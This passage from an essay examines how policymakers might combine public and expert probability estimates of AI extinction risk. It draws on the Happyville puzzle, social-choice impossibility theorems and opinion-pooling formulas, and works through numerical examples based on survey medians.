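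Averaging the public's probability estimates with those of experts would be a poor way to bring in the same values. Like the patient with a low guess about surgery, a citizen who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would lower an expert average of 3% and make AI look more acceptable, even if that citizen finds a 1% chance intolerable.

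## What policy should do when citizens and experts disagree about the facts

Officials sometimes have to decide what to do about a danger that the public believes in and experts don't. *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) presents this problem as a puzzle about an imaginary town of 1,000 adults. The town's drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident thinks may cause its above-average cancer rate. Each really would pay $1,000 a year to get rid of it. The town's Director of Environmental Protection asked the world's ten best risk assessors to test the substance. All ten, including several who work for a campaign group against environmental cancer, found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The Director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

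Portney asked his readers what the annual benefits of removing the substance would be. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, which gives $1 million a year. If only prevented cancers count, the benefit is probably zero. He then changed the story so that the substance came from industry, the $1,000 figure came from a good survey, and somebody had sued the polluter. He asked whether readers who had answered "$1 million" would also make the polluter pay $1 million a year in damages.

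The case for acting on the residents' beliefs is that it is their town and their money. When people buy bottled water, nobody checks their reasons before counting it as a benefit to them. If the treatment cost $600 a person, every resident would feel $400 better off, and nobody outside the town would lose anything. The assessors could also be wrong, as British experts were about the safety of beef.

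The case for acting on the experts' beliefs is that the residents want to avoid cancer, and the treatment almost certainly won't help them do that. The same $600,000 a year could pay for cancer screening. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, by Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, argues that people tend to overreact to very unlikely harms that arouse strong emotions. Governments that follow public opinion may neglect larger dangers. According to a report cited in an article from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, the US Environmental Protection Agency's priorities seemed "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". The agency spent much of its money on lower-level risks such as toxic waste dumps.

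The economist Robert Pollak took up this problem in *Imagined Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1998). Willingness to pay is a poor guide because it combines how much people value avoiding a harm with how likely they think the harm is. Suppose the 1,000 residents of a town each offer $1,000 for water treatment because they believe the water gives them a 1 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer every year. That amounts to $10 million for each death prevented. If the true chance is 1 in 100 million, the same rate makes the treatment worth 10 cents a person, or $100 for the whole town. An analyst can therefore keep the value residents place on preventing a death and replace only their estimate of the risk.

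### When the Director has to predict behaviour

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two kinds of benevolent Director. A *populist* maximises social welfare as calculated from the citizens' beliefs, while a *paternalist* uses his own. Let *q* be the citizens' probability of harm, *p* the Director's, *r* the regulation and *x*(*r*, *q*) what citizens do in response to it. If *W* is social welfare, their aims are:

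populist: choose r to maximise W(r, x(r, q); q)

paternalist: choose r to maximise W(r, x(r, q); p)

The citizens act on *q* in both cases, because the Director can't make them behave as if they shared his beliefs. Salanié and Treich's main result is that even a paternalist who knows the water is safe may invest in cleaning it.

For example, suppose 1,000 frightened residents each spend $700 a year on bottled water, and a treatment system costing $500 per person a year would persuade them to drink tap water again. The town would save $200,000 a year, even if the system prevented no cancers. This only works if the residents trust the treated water, which is doubtful in a town that distrusts every official.

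A government may need to measure public opinion about a danger even if it gives that opinion no weight as evidence. If patients refused a safe and useful AI diagnostic tool because they feared AI, an expensive certification scheme that reassured them could be worth paying for even if it made the tool no safer.

### A calm public and alarmed experts

Suppose that another town's water really is dangerous. The assessors agree that it gives each of the 1,000 residents a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying every year, but the residents don't believe them and would pay nothing for treatment. At $10 million per death prevented, treatment would be worth $10,000 per person a year. A populist Director would leave the water untreated, and about one resident would die each year.

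Anyone who would give Happyville its treatment system purely out of respect for the residents' beliefs should, by the same principle, leave this town without one. Few people would be comfortable with that. They might object that a mistake would only waste money in Happyville but would kill people in this town. That is a reason to guard against the worse mistake, whoever makes it, rather than to defer to the residents.

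The calm residents may have a sensible reason to discount the warnings. The blog post *Robin, Radon, and Regulation* describes the economist Robin Hanson's model, in which safety regulators care more about safety than the public does. If a product is worth $90 to its user and a regulator counts every dollar of harm three times, she will ban it if she expects more than $30 of harm. If she only warns people, they can infer that the expected harm is no more than $30 and keep using the product.

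People may also doubt an AI company that warns of extinction but continues to build more powerful systems. Its behavior is weaker evidence that it doesn't believe the warning, because it has a financial reason to continue even if it does. But if a government says AI could kill everyone and then does very little about it, voters may understandably stay calm.

The AI case doesn't closely match either town. The answer format can change whether the public appears calmer than the experts, as it did in the XPT survey of college graduates. AI experts also disagree with one another, as do citizens, whereas Portney's ten assessors agree and everyone in Happyville has the same fear. To act on "the public's belief" about AI, a government would first have to combine the beliefs of people who think extinction is impossible with those of people who expect it.

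### Why beliefs and values resist combination

One might hope for a procedure that turns everyone's beliefs and values into a single policy. The standard theory of rational choice gives person *i* a probability *Pᵢ* for each possible state of the world and a number *Uᵢ*, called a utility, for how good each outcome is. The person then ranks an option *a* by its expected utility:

EUᵢ(a) = sum over all states s of Pᵢ(s) × Uᵢ(outcome of a in s)

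A rational government, numbered 0, would likewise need one set of probabilities *P₀* and one set of utilities *U₀*. A democratic government would also seem to need to follow the *Pareto principle*, by which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, looked for a general rule for groups that would satisfy four conditions:

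- *Expected utility:* the group chooses the option with the highest EU₀.
- *Separate aggregation:* the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities, so P₀ = F(P₁, …, Pₙ) and U₀ = G(U₁, …, Uₙ).
- *Unanimity on beliefs:* if all members have the same probabilities, the group has them too, so F(P, …, P) = P.
- *Pareto optimality:* the group never chooses *b* if an available option *a* has EUᵢ(a) > EUᵢ(b) for every member.

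They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs can meet all four conditions. Under such a rule, there is some member *d* for whom F(P₁, …, Pₙ) = P_d, whatever the others believe.

Mongin (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* without requiring a general rule. He asked whether any observer could combine the preferences of the members of one fixed group. He assumed that the members and the observer all satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which guarantee that each has probabilities and utilities as above. These axioms also imply that each of them can divide any possible event into less probable ones.

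The observer must satisfy some version of the Pareto principle. *Pareto indifference* means that if EUᵢ(a) = EUᵢ(b) for every member, then EU₀(a) = EU₀(b). *Weak Pareto* means that if EUᵢ(a) > EUᵢ(b) for every member, then EU₀(a) > EU₀(b). *Strong Pareto* requires Pareto indifference and also that the observer prefer *a* whenever at least one member prefers *a* and nobody prefers *b*.

The results also depend on technical conditions, which Mongin (1993) set out in an earlier version of the paper. *Minimum agreement* requires some agreement among the members' preferences. *Affine independence* requires that no member's probabilities, or no member's utilities, are a weighted combination of the other members'.

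| Pareto condition | If probabilities are independent | If utilities are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference, or weak Pareto with minimum agreement | The observer's utilities match one person's | The observer's probabilities match one person's |
| Strong Pareto with minimum agreement | Impossible, unless everyone has the same utilities | Impossible, unless everyone has the same probabilities |

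Without independence, less trivial solutions may exist.

Suppose Ann cares only about hospitals and thinks an economic boom is 80% likely, while Ben cares only about parks and thinks it is 20% likely. An observer who follows Pareto indifference has to rank options by a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. In that sum, a hospital that the city will build only if there is a boom counts four times as much as one it will build only if there isn't. For parks, the ratio is one to four. But an observer with a single probability for the boom must use the same ratio for both, and so can follow Pareto indifference only by giving Ann or Ben no weight.

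Extinction raises a complication because Savage's axioms assume that an outcome is equally valuable in every state of the world, but money is worth little to someone who has died. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin examined what happens without this assumption. He found that if utilities may vary freely between states, the impossibility disappears, but we can no longer infer people's probabilities from their preferences. He also found that in a more limited system that allows this inference, a restricted form of the impossibility returns.

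### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Most writers on these theorems blame the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) argues that society needn't follow unanimous preferences when people hold them for conflicting reasons. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, though either could back down. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win.

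| | First man wins | No duel | Second man wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first man | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Value to the second man | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | −4 | 0 | −4 |

If each man puts his chance of winning at exactly 85%, he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, which is better than the zero he would get by staying at home. He breaks even if his chance of winning is 5/6, or about 83%. The two men's chances must add up to 100%, so they could not both be willing to fight if they agreed on the odds. Yet under the Pareto principle, society should prefer the duel because both men do, even though its total value is −4 whoever wins. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) point out in an earlier version of the paper that at least one of the men must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

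Mongin's example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want their traditional way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing much. Everybody wants the bridge, but each group's support depends on a prediction that the other group rejects. Mongin shows that, in his model, whenever two people differ in their probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many choices for contradictory reasons.

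Support for an AI policy could be spurious in the same way. One person may want a slowdown because she hopes AI will eventually do all human work and thinks haste would provoke a backlash that prevents it. Another may want one because he hopes AI never does that work and thinks delay will stop it.

Even agreement about how to make a decision can be spurious. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a hypothetical amendment whose supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. Both sides will back a two-thirds rule because both expect to win under it. A pollster who finds large majorities in favor of a public vote on AI should therefore also ask respondents which side they expect to win.

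### Does the averaging theorem favour counting everyone?

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler escape the impossibility by applying the Pareto principle only where people's beliefs agree. In their version, if everyone gives the same probabilities to the outcomes of two options and is indifferent between them, society must be indifferent too. They proved that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities and utilities are both linear combinations of individual ones. For the probabilities:

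P₀ = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ, where v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = 1

The proof starts with an event that everyone gives a 50% chance. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so society must be indifferent too and must also give the event 50%. The rest of the proof extends this to events whose probabilities people dispute.

The theorem starts with respect for people's unanimous preferences and ends with a weighted average of their beliefs, known as a linear pool. It doesn't fix the weights, which can be zero or even negative, and Gilboa and colleagues say that more restrictive conditions are needed to rule out a dictator. So although the result can look like a democratic argument for including everyone's credence in an estimate of AI risk, it doesn't guarantee that everyone's credence counts.

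Suppose Happyville has 1,010 adults, including the ten assessors. The 1,000 other residents put the yearly chance of fatal cancer at 1 in 10,000, and the assessors put it at practically zero. Equal weights give a social probability of 0.99 in 10,000, while putting all the weight on the assessors gives practically zero. Both weightings satisfy the theorem, so it can't settle the dispute. One could require everybody's weight to be positive, but then Goldman's guru would gain influence with every follower who merely repeated his opinion.

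The result is worse if the assessors live elsewhere, because all the residents then have the same belief. The average of identical numbers is that same number, so society has to accept 1 in 10,000 regardless of the evidence. The theorem's condition excludes agreement that depends on contradictory beliefs, as in the duel, but not agreement that depends on a shared mistake. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test with the same limitation. It respects unanimity only if some shared belief could justify everyone's preference, which rules out the duel but not Happyville's treatment system.

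Shared beliefs can also mislead when people have different evidence. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each person how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white ball, and someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, every weighted average of their answers is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

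Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, make a related objection to Gilboa and colleagues' theorem. They argue that choosing society's beliefs is an epistemic problem and choosing how to weigh people's welfare is an ethical one, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to solve both. Their own results separate the two, and one of them includes every person's utility in social welfare without restricting what society believes. The formula for averaging beliefs also depends on the conditions imposed. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that a group which also revises its beliefs by Bayes' theorem has to combine its members' beliefs geometrically.

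The democratic part of Gilboa and colleagues' theorem is therefore its treatment of utilities. Two people can want different things without either being mistaken, and a government can owe something to both. But if they assign different probabilities to extinction, at least one estimate is inaccurate, and the theorem can't be used to tell which.

### Deferring, correcting and reassuring

A government that can't reconcile public and expert beliefs can defer to the public's beliefs, try to correct them, or keep the experts' estimate and treat the public's fear as a separate harm.

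Deferring to the public is most attractive when the people who hold a belief agree with one another and also pay for acting on it, as in Happyville. With AI, the people who want a policy are often not the ones who pay for it. Officials would also have to decide which poll to defer to.

Correcting beliefs can be cheaper than acting on them. Suppose Happyville plans to buy a treatment system for $500 a person. New tests by a laboratory that the residents choose would cost $50 a person. If the tests have a one in five chance of convincing residents that they don't need the system, the expected saving is $100, twice the cost of the tests. In the calm town, the same money might save lives. But officials can correct the public only when experts agree on a figure, and AI experts don't. An honest information campaign would have to present both the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates,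 with the reasons for each.

The Director can take the residents seriously without accepting their probability estimate by treating their fear as a harm. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, models well-being as depending on both objective and perceived risk, partly because fear is unpleasant in itself. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, argues that popular perceptions shouldn't determine regulation, but that regulators should count fear and anxiety alongside deaths and injuries because they too reduce welfare. If each Happyville resident's anxiety is as bad as losing $300 a year, a treatment that ends it is worth buying at $200 but not at $500. Even at $200, the Director should first look for a cheaper way to reassure people.

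Fear of AI might do great harm in total and still do less than the danger itself. Suppose worry takes the equivalent of one day of life from each of the world's eight billion people, or about 22 million years in total. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation, or 320 million years if those people had 40 years left on average. So if a warning would help achieve that reduction, a government shouldn't withhold it to spare people the worry. If a policy could lower the risk by at most a thousandth as much, the worry would matter more.

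If a government buys expensive protection to reassure frightened people, companies that sell protection and campaigners who want it have a reason to frighten them. The government can reduce this incentive by spending only what the anxiety itself justifies, and by taking into account the anxiety that its own warnings create.

### The objection of paternalism

Overriding people's beliefs for their own good is paternalistic, and Happyville's residents could fairly resent it. They are adults who have heard the Director's evidence. Officials also make mistakes, and the more power they have over what counts as a fact, the more reason industries have to lobby them.

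The usual reply is that a Director who relies on better evidence serves the residents' own aims. The residents want fewer cancers, and the Director disagrees with them only about how to achieve that. Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, assumes that policy should promote people's expected welfare rather than satisfy their preferences, and accepts that this sometimes involves a degree of paternalism.

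This reply is too quick, because the residents also dispute that the Director knows better. It is convincing in Happyville only because Portney wrote the example so that all ten leading assessors agree, including some who work for campaigners. Where experts are divided or have money at stake, as with AI, officials have a much weaker claim to override anyone.

Leaving people alone is different from agreeing with them. Gilboa and colleagues describe a woman, Mary, who wants coffee and picks the cup she thinks contains it. Everyone else is convinced that it contains tea. Perhaps society shouldn't interfere with her choice, but it doesn't have to conclude that she chose the better cup. Someone can tell her that the coffee is in the other cup and then let her drink whichever she likes.

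A government could treat Happyville similarly. If the residents still want the treatment system after hearing the evidence, they can vote to buy it, and the Director can install it while recording that it will probably prevent no cancers. Portney's lawsuit differs because the residents would be using their belief to take money from somebody else, who is entitled to ask for evidence of harm.

Most decisions about AI can't let each group act on its own belief about the danger. A ban may delay treatment for patients who think the danger is imaginary, while permission exposes other people to a risk that they think is real and have refused to accept. A government that imposes either the delay or the risk should be able to defend its estimate of the danger with evidence. Majority opinion would be a poor justification to give a patient waiting for a drug.

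## What happens when public and expert figures are averaged

Combining the public's and experts' estimates of the risk into one figure requires choosing a formula. In the XPT, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. The college graduates' median was either 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on the answer format. The examples below treat each median as one person's estimate.

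A *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average. If person *i* has credence *pᵢ* and weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, then:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A *geometric pool* multiplies instead of adding. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version uses odds, so that 3% becomes 3/97:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

geometric pool = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

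With two people and equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds.

Someone averaging the two groups' estimates could weight the groups equally or weight each person equally. The tournament had 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and the public sample had 912 graduates, so weighting each person equally gives the public about 92% of the total weight (912/992).

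| | Public says 2% | Public says 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 2.45% | 0.0032% |
| Linear pool, counting heads | 2.08% | 0.24% |
| Geometric pool, counting heads | 2.07% | 0.00001% |

The choice of formula and weights hardly matters if the public's estimate is 2%, but if it is 1 in 30 million, the results range from 1.5% down to about 1 in 10 million, even though the experts' estimate is the same in both cases. In the geometric pool with equal weights, changing only the format of the public's answers lowers the result by a factor of more than 700.

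The linear pool falls much less because it adds the weighted figures. With half the weight, the experts' 3% contributes 1.5 percentage points however low the public's figure is. High answers affect it more, since one person in a hundred who says 100% adds about a percentage point. Very low answers can pull a geometric pool down sharply, and a single zero makes the result zero. Anyone who pooled the public's individual answers geometrically would have to leave out everyone who answers zero, about 13% of American adults by Rethink Priorities' estimate, or invent numbers for them.

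### What justifies each formula

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right formula depends on what the pooled figure is for. If the aim is *procedural*, the figure should represent the members' opinions fairly, which may mean giving everyone equal weight. If the aim is *epistemic*, it should reflect the evidence, so the opinions of competent members should matter most. They conclude that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones, even if competent members get more weight. Geometric and multiplicative pooling can be justified on epistemic grounds, depending on what information the members have.

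Their argument uses axioms, which are conditions that a good pooling rule should arguably meet. Two of them lead to linear pooling:

- *Eventwise independence:* the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give to that event.
- *Unanimity preservation:* if everyone has the same probabilities, the pool has them too.

Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that only linear pools meet both conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes. Dietrich and List connect eventwise independence with a "democratic idea", that people's opinions on an issue should determine the collective opinion on it. Eventwise independence also lets a committee deal with one event at a time, and nobody can change the result for that event by adding others to the agenda.

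The theorem doesn't apply when the only question is whether AI will cause extinction, because that question has just two outcomes. Anyone who gives extinction 3% must give survival 97%, so a geometric pool also meets both conditions. Linear pools become the only option when there is a third outcome, such as a catastrophe that some people survive.

With three outcomes, a geometric pool can change a probability on which the forecasters agree. Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of a global catastrophe at 10%. One divides this into 8% for extinction and 2% for a less severe catastrophe, and the other does the reverse. A linear pool keeps the total at 10%, but a geometric pool over the three outcomes lowers it to about 8.2%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give a similar example with light and heavy rain. Whoever decides how finely to divide the outcomes can therefore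 affect the pooled estimate.

The main argument for geometric pooling is an axiom called *external Bayesianity*. It requires that when everyone receives the same new evidence, updating their credences and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Geometric pools meet this condition, but linear pools generally don't unless one person has all the weight.

Averaging before or after accounting for new evidence can give very different results. Suppose the experts say 3%, the public says 1 in 30 million, and both have equal weight. New evidence then appears that is 100 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The experts should move to 76% and the public to about 1 in 300,000, which gives an average of 38%. But if a compiler averages the original figures before applying the evidence, the result is 60%. An official who controlled when the evidence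 was released could choose between these results, and Dietrich and List want to prevent this kind of manipulation. Geometric pooling gives 0.32% after the evidence in either order, but that figure is no more believable than the 1 in 30 million used to calculate it.

External Bayesianity and unanimity preservation don't quite single out geometric pooling, because they also allow some rules whose weights vary with people's opinions. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) rules these out by requiring that, apart from the final rescaling, the pooled probability of each outcome depend only on the probabilities people give to that outcome. Dietrich and List regard the extra axioms statisticians have used for this purpose as technical and not compelling in themselves.

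### When people know different things

Dietrich and List defend geometric pooling only for people who have the same information and interpret it differently. When people have separate information, their agreement should strengthen the conclusion. If the members of a climate panel start with a low estimate and each reach 90% from private evidence, the group should go above 90%. No average can do that, but a *multiplicative pool* can. For a yes-or-no question on which everyone starts with the same odds, *o₀*, the formula is:

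pooled odds = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀)

Each fraction is the likelihood ratio of one person's private evidence. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy *individualwise Bayesianity*, which means the pooled result is the same whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards.

The formula needs a starting probability, which pollsters don't ask for. If the experts say 3% and the public says 2%, and both started at 1%, the multiplicative pool is 5.9%, because each group's evidence raised its estimate. If both started at 5%, the pool is 1.2%.

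A geometric pool would also be wrong for people with separate evidence, because it gives their combined evidence too little weight. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two people estimating a coin's bias. One sees 20 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 80 in 200. Pooling their conclusions geometrically gives the same result as pooling their original opinions and then learning of 50 heads in 150 tosses, which is half the evidence they have between them.

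AI specialists have read research that most people haven't, while much of the public's information comes from news that specialists have also seen. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a similar case, in which the head of an intelligence agency has seen every report its officers have seen. If they all started with the same credences, there seems to be nothing wrong with adopting the head's opinion and giving the officers no weight. The more AI specialists resemble the agency head, the less reason there is to include anyone else in the average. The comparison fails where lay people have evidence of their own, or where specialists interpret theirs badly.

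An analyst could instead treat each group's answer as evidence and update on it. This is the most principled approach, but it requires two probabilities for every combination of answers the groups might give, one assuming AI will cause extinction and one assuming it won't. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could agree on all these probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the calculation as intractable in its most general form.

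### Defences of the linear average

Elkin and Pettigrew don't think linear pooling's failure to meet external Bayesianity is a devastating objection. They imagine two equally knowledgeable racegoers, Daniel, who thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang, who thinks it very unlikely. When they learn that she won, Daniel's forecasts for today's race should arguably get more weight, because his prediction was better.

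In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa worked out how the weights must change for the order not to matter. If the experts start with weight *w* and gave the new evidence a probability of *e*, while the public gave it a probability of *f*, then:

new expert weight = w × e / (w × e + (1 − w) × f)

In the earlier example, suppose the surprising event had a probability of 0.5 if AI will cause extinction and 0.005 if it won't. The experts would then have given the event a probability of about 2%, and the public about 0.5%. The experts' weight rises from 50% to 80%, and averaging the revised credences with the new weights gives 60%, the same as averaging the original credences and then revising the average.

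This makes linear pooling easier to defend as a way of following the evidence, but removes much of its democratic appeal. The public's weight has fallen from 50% to 20% because the public made a poor prediction. Someone who included the public because everyone is owed an equal say can't accept that reduction, for the same reason that nobody should lose part of their vote for misjudging the economy.

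A second defence is about which figures a group's members could accept. A compiler seems to have chosen badly if there is another figure that every member expects to be more accurate than the published one. Elkin and Pettigrew report a proof that, for a standard family of accuracy measures that includes the Brier score, linear pools (weighted averages) always avoid this problem and no other figures do. They think this matters when members have to stand behind the result, as when company executives face a lawsuit over what the company believed.

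This argument rules out very little in the AI example, so it doesn't help anyone choose a figure. If the experts say 3% and the public says 2%, every figure between them is a linear pool with some weights. If the public says 1 in 30 million, even the geometric pool's 0.0032% is a linear pool that gives the experts about 0.1% of the weight. Poll respondents and tournament experts also aren't much like company executives, since they don't act together and nobody holds them jointly responsible for anything.

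Elkin and Pettigrew also point out that, whenever a group's members disagree, an equally weighted linear pool is the only rule guaranteed to have a smaller squared error than the members' average squared error. This gives a local official a reason to average if they know nothing about a housing project, have phoned several experts and would otherwise pick one at random. But an official who has one estimate from AI specialists and another from a poll doesn't have to choose at random.

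Averaging causes a problem even when the official trusts both sources. Suppose she would adopt the specialists' or the superforecasters' estimate if she heard only one, and the average if she heard both. If she hears the specialists say 3%, her credence is 3%, so she must expect the average to be 3%. The expected value of the superforecasters' estimate must then also be 3%. The same reasoning applies with the groups swapped. She can meet both conditions only if she is certain that the two groups will never disagree. Elkin and Pettigrew note that a large range of other formulas have this problem.

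A linear pool can also make two events look related when neither group thinks they are. Suppose the experts think Congress has a 60% chance of passing some law, the public thinks 20%, and both groups are sure the law would have no effect on extinction. If the experts put extinction at 3% and the public at 1 in 30 million, averaging their probabilities for each combination of outcomes implies a 2.25% chance of extinction if the law passes and 1% if it doesn't. The law seems to more than double the danger only because the experts consider both the law and extinction more likely than the public does.

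Dietrich and List reply to objections of this kind that a pool needn't preserve every coincidental lack of correlation, but here both groups have a view about what the law would do. Geometric pooling over the four combinations of law and extinction would avoid the error, and would keep the probabilities adding up to 100% even when a respondent's own don't. By contrast, averaging a lay respondent's 10% for extinction and 95% for survival with an expert's 3% and 97% gives a total of 102.5%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that geometric pools avoid this only because the formula rescales the results.

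### What the weights mean

Weighting groups by accuracy reflects how reliable each one is, and it gave the public a weight of about 6% in the earlier example. Weighting by headcount counts each person once, so everyone has equal standing.

The public's 92% weight in the XPT survey isn't a good measure of equal standing, because it depends on how many graduates the organisers paid. With 80 graduates, the public would have had 50% of the weight, and with 9,120 it would have had 99%. The 80 experts also included specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war. Equal standing would require counting everyone alive. Eighty experts among eight billion people would have a hundred-millionth of the weight, so the result would be the public's figure.

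Weighting the two groups equally gives each expert as much influence as about 11 graduates, which is too much if people should count equally. It also assumes that the graduates' median is as accurate as the experts', and the public's record on shorter-range questions gives us no reason to believe that.

Suppose a compiler gives the public 49% of the weight, halfway between 6% and 92%. If the public's estimate is 2%, the combined figure is about 2.5%. This isn't the compiler's best estimate of the risk, because most of the public's weight has nothing to do with accuracy. It also doesn't measure what people want, because thinking that something has a 2% chance of happening isn't a preference about what to do. If the combined figure rises next year, readers won't be able to tell whether experts have new evidence, the public has become more worried or the compiler has changed the weights.

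Dietrich and List distinguish between a consensus, which members adopt as their own opinion, and a compromise, which they use only when acting for the group. The 2.5% isn't a consensus, because neither group has adopted it. It could be a compromise if a government used it on everyone's behalf. The theorem of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler doesn't determine how much weight each group should get, although it may seem to support such a compromise.

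### Counting the public twice

Suppose the public decides it will tolerate at most a 1% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of some AI project. The superforecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. If that figure applies to the project, it can go ahead. But if an official first averages it with the public's estimate of 2%, the result is 1.19%, and the project has to stop.

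The public has now influenced the decision twice. When it chose the limit, it could take into account how terrible extinction would be and how little control people have over the danger. Its answer about probability then raised the estimate that the official compares with that limit. If dread pushed up that answer, it both lowered the limit and raised the estimate.

The second influence is also arbitrary. If the public answers in odds, the average is 0.19% and the project can go ahead. It can also go ahead if the official keeps the 2% but uses a geometric pool, which gives 0.87%. The decision would depend on the survey's answer format and the averaging formula, even though the danger and the public's limit are the same in every case. Averaging can also override the limit, as with the surgical patient's low guess. The specialists' 3% should stop the project, but weighting every person equally,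 with the answers in odds, gives 0.24%, which would let it go ahead.

A defender of averaging could reply that the public contributes both a value and a belief, and that each counts once. The same person can legitimately contribute both, as a superforecaster who votes does. But the belief should have only as much weight as its accuracy justifies. With 6% of the weight in a linear pool, the public would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.48%, which is below the 1% limit, so the project could still go ahead. The public would need about 38% of the weight to raise the estimate to the limit.

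### The case for mixing anyway

The best practical argument for a mixed figure is that it protects against a bias the experts share. In a linear pool that gives experts half the weight, an error in their estimate shifts the result by only half as much. The result also never falls below half their estimate, so their warnings can't be dismissed altogether.

Averaging in the public's estimate protects well against expert error only if the public errs in the other direction or by less than the experts. If the true figure is 5%, adding the public's 2% to the superforecasters' 0.38% helps. If the true figure is 0.3%, the specialists' 3% is ten times too high, and after adding the public's 2% the average is still more than eight times too high. It makes more sense to add a group with a better record and different interests. The specialists and superforecasters are an obvious pair, with an average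 of 1.69%, though an official would still need a reason to think the truth lies between them.

People might also trust a figure more if they had a part in it, and an estimate that nobody believes is of little use to a government. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same figure and telling only some of them that it includes the public's answers. Even if including those answers increased trust, the effect might not last once people learned that a different answer format would have changed the figure from 2.5% to 1.5%. Those who suspect that experts are out of touch may also want to see where experts and the public disagree, which an average hides.

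Reporting the two figures separately is nearly as simple as averaging them. "Specialists say 3% and the public says 2%" fits in one sentence, which is often all officials have to summarise a dispute, and it lets people check later which group made better forecasts. An average of 2.5% is easy to print and remember, but readers can't interpret it without knowing the weights, the formula and the answer format.

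### Reporting the groups separately

To report each group's estimates separately, researchers must ask every group about the same outcome by the same date and in the same format. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, in May and June 2026. It asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

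Here the public gives the lowest estimate of any group. Averaging its answer with the experts' would give 48.5%, so an event that experts think more likely than not would be reported as slightly less likely than not. Readers of the average also wouldn't learn that the public expects far less harm of this kind than the experts do.

Publishing each group's answers can also correct people's impressions of one another's views. Karger and colleagues found that XPT participants strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

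Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a formal version of separate reporting, in which a group keeps its members' credences as a set instead of merging them. Of the approaches they compare, only this one meets all of their axioms, including external Bayesianity. But the set has no weights, so a single outlier who answers 99% counts as much as anyone else. In a poll of thousands, the range would probably run from 0% to 100%. A median for each group is more informative, though it hides disagreement within the group.

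The main weakness of separate reporting is that it gives a government no guidance on what to do. Campaigners can quote whichever figure suits them, and an official setting a safety standard still has to decide which estimate to use.

### A small weight based on accuracy

If an official needs one estimate, they could give the public whatever weight its tested accuracy justifies. With 6% of the weight, a public answer of 2% would lower the specialists' 3% to 2.94% in a linear pool and 2.93% in a geometric one. An answer of 1 in 30 million would lower it to 2.82% in a linear pool and 1.34% in a geometric one. A small weight therefore protects an estimate from a bad answer format much better in a linear pool, even though Dietrich and List's epistemic argument favours the geometric one.

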